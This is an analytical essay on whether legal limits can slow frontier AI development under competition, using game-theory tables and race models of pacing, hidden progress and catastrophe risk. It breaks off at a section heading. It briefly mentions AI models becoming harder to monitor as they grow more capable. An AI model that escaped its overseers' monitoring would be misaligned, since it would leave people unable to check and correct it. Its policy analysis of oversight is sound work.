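# Binding legal limits on technology development under market competition

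## What the question asks and why competition makes it hard

Governments limit what competing companies may do in almost every industry. A drug maker cannot sell a new medicine in the United States before the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and factories face limits on what they can discharge into rivers. Most such rules concern goods on sale or how companies make them. Rules that forbid companies to develop a technology, or limit how fast they develop it, are rarer. People disagree about whether such rules can hold when several companies, and the governments behind them, compete to develop the technology first.

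A *binding limit* is a legal rule on what a firm may develop, build or test, and unlike a promise, it is backed by penalties. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic, offered to let outside evaluators work inside his company, much as supervisors work inside banks. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties.

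The question is now pressing for AI because the companies that train the most capable models, known as *frontier developers*, are asking for limits that they decline to adopt alone. For example, Anthropic's original safety policy included a pledge to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the decision to a "collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one developer stops while others continue. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

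The policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and no competitor is about to catch up, or if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. Neither condition covers the ordinary case of a close rival with doubtful safeguards, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing then too.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei asked for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." OpenAI called for shared limits the same day.

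Some AI firms have slowed down alone, so the claim that none can is too strong if read literally. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But firms appear to do less alone than they want required of everyone. Anthropic now waits 14 days before a new model may help build its successor, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026) points out this gap in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One company's choice is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if *unilateral restraint* (slowing down while rivals remain free to go on) hurts a firm more than a *common rule* that applies to every competitor.

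### Limits on products, on conduct and on development

A product limit restricts which products may reach buyers, through a sales ban, a recall, or required approval before sale. A conduct limit requires a firm to test, keep records, report accidents or admit inspectors, but leaves it free to build what it likes. A development limit bans building a technology, caps its development, or imposes a waiting period on it.

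Amodei's proposed law combines conduct rules and development rules. The conduct rules would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. The development rules would impose a waiting period for models that help to build other models, and safety thresholds that a company would have to meet before going further. The bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders is clearly a development rule. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes it as a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI.

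Limits on development are harder to impose than limits on sales, partly because development happens inside the firm, out of public view. An AI company can use a new model to help build the next one before any customer sees it. Development rules also have to take effect before the harm occurs, and regulators can guess badly. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, note that the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages and never used the phrase "large language model". They also note that by 1962 the American nuclear regulator accepted applications only for "proven" reactor designs, which helped lock the industry into a type that few at the time thought the safest or most efficient.

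Bryan and Teodoridis add that a limit on the size of AI models might block progress on alignment, since evidence was growing in 2024 that more complex models are easier to align with their users' intentions. That point has held up only in part, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that only specific, foreseeable and preventable harms justify a restriction in advance. Most proposals to limit AI development concern harms that nobody can specify so exactly.

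### Two firms, with and without a law

An example with two firms, A and B, shows how competition affects restraint. Each firm chooses to develop a technology carefully or fast, and its profit depends on both firms' choices.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
| **A is fast** | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

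If B is careful, A earns 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 4 by going fast and 2 by being careful. Going fast earns A 2 more either way, and the same holds for B, so both go fast and earn 4 each. That outcome is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both firms would still prefer that both be careful, since each would then earn 6. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

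A law that fines any firm for going fast can change this outcome. Going fast is worth exactly 2 more than taking care, so an expected penalty above 2 makes care the better choice. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability that the authorities impose it, so a fine of 10 works if that probability exceeds 0.2. At a probability of 0.25, the expected penalty is 2.5. A fast firm then expects to earn 5.5 against a careful rival, compared with 6 if it takes care, and 1.5 against a fast rival, compared with 2. Both firms choose care, nobody pays a fine, and each earns 6 instead of the 4 it earned without the law. A firm in this position can therefore sincerely ask the government to restrain it while refusing to slow down first.

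The economist Thomas Schelling made the pattern famous with ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a magazine report of a player who called it foolish to play without a helmet, but did so because the others did, and said that nobody would mind a compulsory rule. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skated without helmets almost always favoured such a rule in secret ballots. The rule was still slow to come. Team owners did not want it, according to the teaching site EconPort, because they feared that players who all looked alike would be harder to market. So agreement among competitors does not guarantee a rule when someone else decides.

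The two firms might instead sign a contract to be careful, but antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, obstructs some such contracts. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

### The public-interest case

So far the example counts only the firms' profits. The usual argument for regulation rests on *externalities*, which are costs or benefits of a firm's choice that fall on others and that the firm therefore leaves out of its decision. Suppose each fast firm also imposes an expected loss of 3 on outsiders. Two fast firms then produce 8 in profit and 6 in harm, for a net gain of 2, compared with 12 from two careful firms.

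In that version the firms and the public want the same law, but their interests can differ. Suppose the profit when both firms race rises from 4 each to 7 each and nothing else changes. The firms now earn 14 together by racing and 12 under the law, so both will lobby against it, even though the net total after counting the harm is 8 without the law and 12 with it. Firms that ask for regulation are therefore a special case, and the public-interest argument does not depend on them.

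Whether a legal limit helps depends on whether racing harms or benefits outsiders. Bryan and Teodoridis describe two externalities with opposite effects. Firms rush unsafe products to market because they collect the reward for being first and bear only part of the damage. They also do too little research, because later inventors build on their work without paying. If each fast firm in the original table gave outsiders a benefit of 3 instead of a loss, racing would be worth 14 in total and the law would be a mistake. Amodei, who argues for slowing down, also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

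Some industry leaders accept that AI carries risks but see no need for a new limit. TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks competition and liability already give each company enough reason to be safe, and that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia would apply existing damages law first. In the example, liability works like the fine, because a firm that expects to pay more than 2 in damages for going fast will take care without a new statute. Bryan and Teodoridis likewise find more support in economic theory for liability than for bans when nobody knows which path is dangerous. Liability is weak against harms too large for the firm to pay for or too diffuse for a court to trace. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, in a passage that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing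 the Frontier Essay*.

### Three ways the law can fail

The good result above assumes that the law applies to both firms, that both can obey it, and that the authorities can tell who breaks it.

If firm B is in a country where the law does not apply, it goes fast whatever firm A does. A earns 2 by being careful and would earn 1.5 by going fast, after an expected penalty of 2.5, so it is careful. The law has cut A's profit from 4 to 2 and raised B's from 4 to 8. If the danger comes mainly from whichever firm is ahead, the public has gained little.

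With more than two firms, whether a legal limit benefits the firms it covers depends on how many it covers. Schelling uses *k* for the size of the smallest group that gains from restraining itself while everyone else carries on. In the two-firm table *k* is 2, so both firms must hold back. Suppose instead that there are eleven firms, and that a careful firm earns 2 and a fast one 4, plus 0.4 for each other firm that is careful. (With a single rival and a bonus of 4, this gives the original table.) If a law covers seven of them, each of the seven earns 4.4, slightly more than the 4 they would all earn in an open race, while each of the four outside earns 6.8. The seven resent the other four but still gain. Schelling thought that in whaling the number of unrestrained ships mattered more than the number of restrained ones. If enough ships hunt without limit, no group of the others can gain by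 holding back.

The law could also cover both firms but define "careful" so that only A can comply, for instance by requiring paperwork that only a large company can afford. B then leaves the market, and A, alone, earns, say, 10. A prefers this law to the even-handed one, which would give it 6, and prefers either to no law. We therefore can't tell from A's public support for "regulation" which law it has in mind.

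Finally, suppose breaches are hard to detect, and the probability of the fine of 10 drops to 0.05. The expected penalty is then 0.5, so both firms go fast and each expects to earn 3.5, less than with no law. A firm that obeys anyway earns 2 while its rival expects 7.5. To make firms careful again, the fine would have to exceed 40, which is five times the most either firm can earn and more than it could pay. Better detection is the more practical remedy, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

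### Four positions and the evidence that would bear on them

Some argue that competition makes limits on development impossible, because firms and states that adopt a profitable or powerful technology outgrow those that do not. In their view, a law can at most change who builds the technology. The AI start-up Mechanize argued a strong version of this in an essay titled "The future of AI is already written". Drago's *Technocalvinism* replied that total determinism is false and that people can steer which technologies come first. A milder version of the argument blames slow legislatures. Laws with real penalties that failed to delay a technology, or that governments repealed once rivals pulled ahead, would support the position. The position would be much weaker if firms had wanted a technology and been able to build it, but had not done so for decades because of a law. Bans on technologies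 that nobody was eager to build are not evidence for either side.

The opposite view is that competition makes limits necessary, and that a uniform law removes the obstacle that competition creates. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* argues that once the same rules bind every frontier developer, safety stops being a competitive disadvantage. The best evidence would be that firms which had refused to hold back alone did so together once a common rule took effect, and remained profitable. Formal race models, which add uncertainty and unequal rivals to the two-firm table, can show when to expect this but not that it happens. Widespread secret evasion of the rule would be evidence against the view.

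A third camp accepts that limits can hold but expects them to serve established companies. This is the charge of *regulatory capture*, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's plan, saying that big laboratories can absorb its fixed costs. As the South Korean news site OhmyNews reports in *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks also says that Anthropic is lobbying for rules that start at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ that frontier models use, and that these rules would therefore cover small firms. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' pleas for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

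A low threshold could also be set in good faith, since safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. A large firm's support for a rule doesn't show whether the rule is fair, because firm A in the example favours both the fair law and the rigged one. Better evidence would be what happens to small firms and new entrants after the rule takes effect, who proposed its thresholds, and whether those thresholds were set according to the danger or only the cost of complying.

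The remaining position is that limits work only if they apply across borders. Amodei partly agrees. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but he thinks democratic countries can slow down somewhat on their own. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make this objection weaker than Amodei allows, and wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that bound every relevant party. President Trump resists restrictions largely because of the same worry about foreign competitors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The position would gain support if research, staff and investment moved abroad after a national limit and foreign rivals closed the gap. It would lose support if foreign governments copied the limit,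 or if the restrained country kept its lead.

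## Economic models of when rival firms slow down without a law

In the two-firm table, each company chose once, and going fast paid more whatever the rival did. Real companies choose repeatedly and can see at least some of what their rivals are doing, which may be enough for them to hold back without a law. Economists have studied this possibility with models that grew out of work on patents.

Around 1980, Glenn Loury, Partha Dasgupta, Joseph Stiglitz and others modelled firms racing to invent something first. In the early versions, each firm decided once how much to spend on research. Economists used these to study how the number of rivals affected the speed of invention. In later versions, firms could watch each other's progress and respond, so a firm could overtake its rival or reduce its effort when it fell behind. The worst that could happen to a firm in these models was to lose the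 race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a danger that research creates for every firm at once.

### A race in which each team chooses once

An earlier model of a dangerous race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

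Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the races the team would have won anyway, which with n equal teams is one race in n. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team expects to win less often, so its own safety cuts put it at risk less often, while the advantage it gets from them stays the same.

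The formulas for the other cases show how knowledge changes the result. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| What teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and the safety level it chooses depends on its lead over the runner-up. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

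There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity between teams is low, it is safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own, though it is safest if they know no team's capability, including their own. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

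Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging mergers. Their model can't show whether teams would keep promises to go slowly, since each team picks its safety level once and never sees whether the others kept their promises.

### Two firms that can change speed

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can respond to each other at any moment. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. When it is above, both firms face a *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster happens per unit of time given that it has not yet happened. The hazard may grow as the leader moves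 further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

At any moment before a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a profit of e^(αA − βB). A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing. If r is the rate at which firms discount the future and S(t) is the probability that no disaster has happened by time t, the firm's payoff is

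∫ e^(−rt) · S(t) · e^(αA(t) − βB(t)) dt, from now onwards.

*Racing* means going at speed 1 forever, whatever happens. Under *pacing*, two tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader either keeps going for a while or holds back to let its rival draw level, whichever gives it the higher payoff.

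Take years as the unit of time, with r = 0.15, α − β = 0.10 and g = 0.5, and suppose that the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold. Two firms that start level on the threshold, each earning 1 a year, have these prospects:

- If both pace, profits grow at 0.5 × 10% = 5% a year with no danger. Discounted at 15%, that stream is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 to each firm.
- If both race, profits grow at 10% a year but may end at any time. The stream is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + hazard), or 1/(0.05 + hazard).

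Both firms are better off pacing if the hazard is above 5% a year and racing if it is below that. The general formula for this break-even hazard is (1 − g)(α − β).

### Why a shared interest in pacing is not enough

Both firms gain from pacing when the hazard exceeds 5%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing becomes an equilibrium at that point, but that racing also remains one until the hazard passes a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. If α is 0.20, β is 0.10 and g is 0.5, the higher cutoff is 10% a year.

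| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 7% | 10 | 8.3 | Both |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. If a firm drops from speed 1 to speed 0.5 while its rival races, its profit growth falls by 0.5 × 0.20, or 10 percentage points a year. If the rival slows as well, the firm regains 0.5 × 0.10, or 5 points, because the rival's progress was reducing its profit growth, so its net loss is 5 points. At a hazard of 7%, escaping the danger is worth losing 5 points but not 10. A firm that slows alone also escapes the danger only if it is in front, since the hazard depends on the leader.

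In one of the paper's examples, a small leader starts on the threshold and considers slowing until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from that point on. If the rival never stops racing, slowing earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race.

Between the cutoffs, the firms no longer face the prisoner's dilemma of the two-firm table. Each would pace if it expected the other to, and neither would gain by breaking away, because its rival would immediately race to catch up. Whether they pace depends on what each expects the other to do, and the theory does not predict which equilibrium will occur.

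When the hazard is above the higher cutoff, a firm with a small lead gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows. A plan to race whatever happens then fails, because Fudenberg and Koh require a firm's plan to be its best choice from every position, including positions that never arise. They also consider a plan in which both firms pace until one stops pacing, after which both race forever. For hazards up to the higher cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which requires a hazard at or above the same lower cutoff as before. The threat therefore does not let firms pace at a hazard of 3%.

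Timing also matters because a pause does not remove the danger at once. A capability already above the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold catches up. At a hazard of 7%, two tied firms in the example will accept a pause of at most about 20 months. If they have already raced past the threshold for longer than that, they prefer to continue, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. At a hazard of 12%, they would accept a pause of nearly four years.

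Stronger competition widens the range in which both equilibria exist. If α is 0.50 and β is 0.40, each firm's profit depends much more on its position relative to its rival. The difference is still 0.10, so the payoffs from joint pacing and joint racing don't change. But the higher cutoff rises from 10% to 25%, so a firm that expects its rival to race will now race at much higher levels of danger.

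Firms can also cooperate to continue risky development. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms are patient enough relative to the gains from progress (precisely, when r plus the hazard is less than α), they can both do better by taking turns at risky development than by staying on the threshold. At a hazard of 7%, the more competitive version of the example meets this condition and the original does not.

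### Hidden progress

So far, each firm could always see its rival's capability. To allow for AI models that companies use internally before release, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A rival sees the model only at deployment, which is also when the model starts to earn profits and create danger.

A firm can cheat during the lag before its rival notices. If both have agreed to advance at speed g, with full speed equal to 1, a firm that secretly races for the whole lag builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. The lead is permanent because the rival, once it starts racing too, cannot go faster than full speed. Pacing survives only if the lag is short enough that the profit from this lead does not outweigh the danger and the lost cooperation.

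With the example's original numbers and a hazard of 7%, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 4.7 years. The maximum falls to about one year at a hazard of 5.5%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing. In the more competitive market (α = 0.50, β = 0.40), it is a little under one year even at a hazard of 7%. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough for pacing, and at or above the higher cutoff, pacing is possible at any lag.

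Fudenberg and Koh also find that joint racing remains possible at every positive lag, even when hazards are high. This result uses a weaker test, in which each firm's plan need only be its best reply to the other's at the start. They still conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an evaluator who works inside the company, because this shortens the lag.

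This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information made the race more dangerous, because the information is of a different kind. In their model, a team learns how close its rivals are and then makes a single choice, so the information can only tempt it to take more risk. When firms can revise their choices, each learns whether its rival has sped up and can respond, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. A scheme that showed inspectors whether a company was exceeding an agreed speed, without telling rivals exactly how capable its models were, might deter cheating without making the race more dangerous.

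Seeing a rival stop matters even more if stopping is final. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, because it loses its teams and infrastructure, and that the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, competition advances the technology only a limited distance, but that can still be much too far. In one example, profits grow at 30% per unit of time as the technology advances. Both firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.30 if they always split the market equally, but only when it reaches 0.80 if market shares depend moderately on who is ahead.

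When news of a stop arrives late, each firm wants to stop second, because the first to stop is stuck with its current technology while the other keeps improving and the danger continues. If news travels slowly enough, both firms can race forever, which makes disaster certain. With fast detection, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but they overshoot by an amount roughly proportional to the delay. If each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, faster detection means a firm loses less by stopping first to show good faith, but also loses less by waiting for the other to stop. When trust is low, no equilibrium avoids disaster.

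### More firms and other assumptions

Most of these results concern two firms. Fudenberg and Koh extend one of them, the limit on how far firms go when they immediately see each other stop, to any number of firms. It still holds because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and reason the same way. Fudenberg and Koh do not extend the results on delayed news or on the two equilibria, which seem less likely to hold with many firms because a single firm that keeps racing can leave all of them in danger.

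Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. If the industry's total resources stay fixed and more firms share them, the firms together put more into speed, and the technology is more dangerous when it arrives. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows.

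In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms in a market above a critical size race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. Whether it also makes the outcome more dangerous depends on whether the market is above the critical size. With few firms, extra resources may go into safety as well as speed.

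They are more hopeful than Fudenberg and Koh about a firm that slows down alone. According to the same article, if one company can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may gain. The difficulty is making the commitment credible, as Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause showed.

Another assumption is that the disaster is shared and that firms judge it correctly. If a disaster ruined only the firm that caused it, the rival would have less reason to respond to a slowdown. Even a shared disaster does not always restrain firms. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to move first, the catastrophe cancels out of the rivals' calculations. If a firm expects its rival to go ahead anyway, the catastrophe is equally likely whoever is first, so only the prize affects its decision. The results differ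 because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid the danger by slowing together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies game theory to two states instead of two firms, and self-interest can lead to a moratorium there too.

Firms may also misjudge the hazard. Suppose the true figure is 8% a year, and one firm knows this but its rival believes it is 3%. By its own estimate, the optimistic firm can secure at least 12.5 by racing, whatever the other does, and only 10 by pacing, so it races. The other firm then faces a rival that will not slow down, and because 8% is below the higher cutoff of 10%, its best reply is to race too. One firm's optimism can therefore lead both to race, and the heads of AI companies disagree in public about how dangerous their products are.

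The models are probably too pessimistic about firms slowing down because they assume that development costs nothing, whereas a firm that slowed down would save a great deal of money. But a company that must soon repay investors behaves like one with a high discount rate, which favours racing when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold.

A more doubtful assumption is that safety progresses at the same rate whatever the firms do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues more realistically make safety compete with speed for resources. If safety research also needs access to the most capable models, a slowdown would also hold back the threshold. In the example, reducing g from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the hazard at which pacing becomes worthwhile from 5% to 8%, and the hazard above which racing stops being an equilibrium from 10% to 16%.

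These percentages are not estimates for AI, because the parameters in Fudenberg and Koh's models and in the worked example here are illustrative. The models contain no data on what real firms did, but they can show which facts would matter.

### When firms' own incentives fall short

Firms have the least reason to slow down when the hazard is lowest, which is also when a law may be needed most. In the original example, a hazard of 4% a year makes racing worth 11.1 to each firm and pacing worth 10. Both firms prefer to race, so no voluntary pact would last. If they race, the probability of a disaster within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. These payoffs include only the firms' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also took social losses into account.

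Let K be the cost of a disaster to outsiders, measured in years of one firm's current profit. If the public discounts the future at 15% a year, as the firms do, the expected cost of racing to outsiders is K × 0.04/(0.15 + 0.04), or about 0.21K. Pacing costs the two firms 2.2 together, so a law that made them pace would be worthwhile if K were more than about 10.5, leaving aside what customers lose when progress slows. A disaster that ended an entire industry could easily do more damage than that. But pacing would always be against the firms' interests, so the law's penalties could never lapse.

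When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, a law could instead work by giving each firm the reason it needs to expect the other to slow down. The law would then need little enforcement, because once both firms slow down, neither gains by speeding up again as long as each can see what the other is doing. A public agreement with inspectors might work the same way.

Some remarks by industry leaders seem to fit this case. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. But firms in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answer. The two situations differ in whether a firm would keep pausing once its rivals had paused. The leaders' answers do not settle that, so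 they are weak evidence that a voluntary agreement would hold.

At the highest hazards, the model's two firms slow down without a law if both judge the danger correctly and begin before they are too far above the threshold. The case for a law then depends on the chance that they misjudge the danger or start too late. A regulator who thought the hazard was 12% could impose a slowdown on firms that believed it was 3%, but this helps only if the regulator's estimate is better. The companies know more about their unreleased models than any government does, so to make a good estimate, a regulator would need much the same inside access that would let the firms check on each other.

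## Economic models of what a legal limit does to a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can watch each other and slow down together, so at some levels of danger they need no law. In Gan's model, each firm chooses one speed at the start and keeps it. Firms cannot respond when a rival changes pace, so the model's assumptions guarantee that a pact without penalties fails. The model is more useful for estimating what a law setting the same speed for everyone could add than for judging whether such pacts can work.

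### The race and its danger

In Gan's model, three firms each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety always gets 5%, and each firm chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this the takeoff period.

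Computing power doubles every six months whatever the firms do, and research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed. A firm that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% therefore lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1.

In Gan's model, using a capable AI model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody yet knows its properties. A year of safety research cuts both risks at every later stage to about 36% of what they would have been. A slower firm reaches each stage knowing more about safety, but it also spends more months exposed to risk there. If safety research had no effect, delay would only add danger, and even a coordinated industry would not slow down.

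A firm's expected payoff is

S × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ),

where S is the probability that no firm causes a catastrophe, T is the month in which the firm finishes, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. B is what every firm keeps if there is no catastrophe. Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, worth three times B, and p is the firm's chance of winning it. Finishing first helps but does not settle the matter. A firm that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize with probability 55%, compared with 33% when all three are level.

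### The hurdle for one more month

Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger for a firm to accept it. If all firms delay together, a month reduces the prize's present value by only the 0.25% discount, because one of them still wins it. The industry therefore keeps delaying until another month would cut the cumulative hazard by less than 0.25 percentage points.

A single racing firm that delays also falls behind its rivals. In the three-firm scenario, a month's delay loses it 0.25% through discounting and another 2.5% through lower odds of winning, or 2.75% in total. Its own research causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes only a third of what a joint delay would. It therefore accepts the delay only if a joint delay would cut the hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points, which is 33 times the cut a coordinated industry would require.

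| Scenario | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at the pace best for the three firms | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two firms race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four firms race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

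Using 0.06% of computing power for research is close to a pause at first. But the firm's computing power doubles more than eleven times in 69 months, so by the end that 0.06% is more than all the computing power the firm had at the start.

If one firm alone adopts the 0.06% research share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule achieves. If one firm alone adopts a milder limit of 5% or 10%, it achieves 28% or 30% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

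The firms would welcome the common rule in this scenario. With Gan's figures, the payoff formula gives each firm an expected payoff more than three times as high under the rule as in the race, because the firm is much more likely to survive. But the rule maximises only the firms' joint payoff. A legislature that also counted the customers who wait longer for better AI, or the outsiders whom a catastrophe would harm, would choose a different pace.

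### How much rests on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than estimating them from data. Gan assumed that racing firms devote half their computing power to research, then set the pull of the prize at the strength that would make them do so. The prize therefore accounts for most of the speed because of how Gan set up the model, and this is not a finding. The exercise does show that impatience and the neglect of rivals' losses could not explain such a fast race if the firms believed the danger was 75%.

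Firms may not believe the danger is great. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, although these do not assume a full-speed takeoff. At a risk below about 11.8%, firms in the model would put more than half their computing power into research even with no prize to win. Fast development is therefore equally consistent with firms pursuing a large prize despite great danger and with firms that see little danger. A law that reduced the prize would slow the first kind of firm much more than the second.

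Gan also recalculates the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A racing firm's hurdle falls to 1.7 percentage points a month, about seven times the coordinated industry's. The common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%. Its research share is 0.72%, which by Gan's formula means a takeoff period of about 48 months. The firms' expected payoff rises by only about a fifth, so the rule would do less good than in the 75% case and firms would support it much less. Removing the prize first closes 69% of the gap between the race and the common rule, compared with 91% in the 75% case. If firms already account for the whole hazard of their own research, removing the prize closes only 20% of the gap, compared with 39%.

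Other assumptions matter less. If the takeoff period at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months and leaves a 4% probability of catastrophe. The direction of the result stays the same under most of these changes, but the 69-month figure is not a recommendation.

The number of firms matters because each added firm gives the others another rival whose prize they can take, and leaves each firm causing a smaller share of the total hazard. The racing hurdle is 5.0 points a month with two firms, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four, assuming that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of firms. If each new firm instead adds its own full hazard, firms can race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which run from one firm to five.

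In Gan's model, firms slow to the coordinated pace without a speed limit if they must all publish their capability findings immediately. No firm could get ahead, so there would be no reward for speed. Each firm's research would also advance all the others, so each would take into account the full risk that its research adds. Delays in publication or research kept private would restore some of the incentive to race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out. A legal requirement to publish would be about as hard to enforce as a cap on research, since inspectors would have to know what a firm had found to tell whether it had withheld anything.

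### Safety requirements without a speed limit

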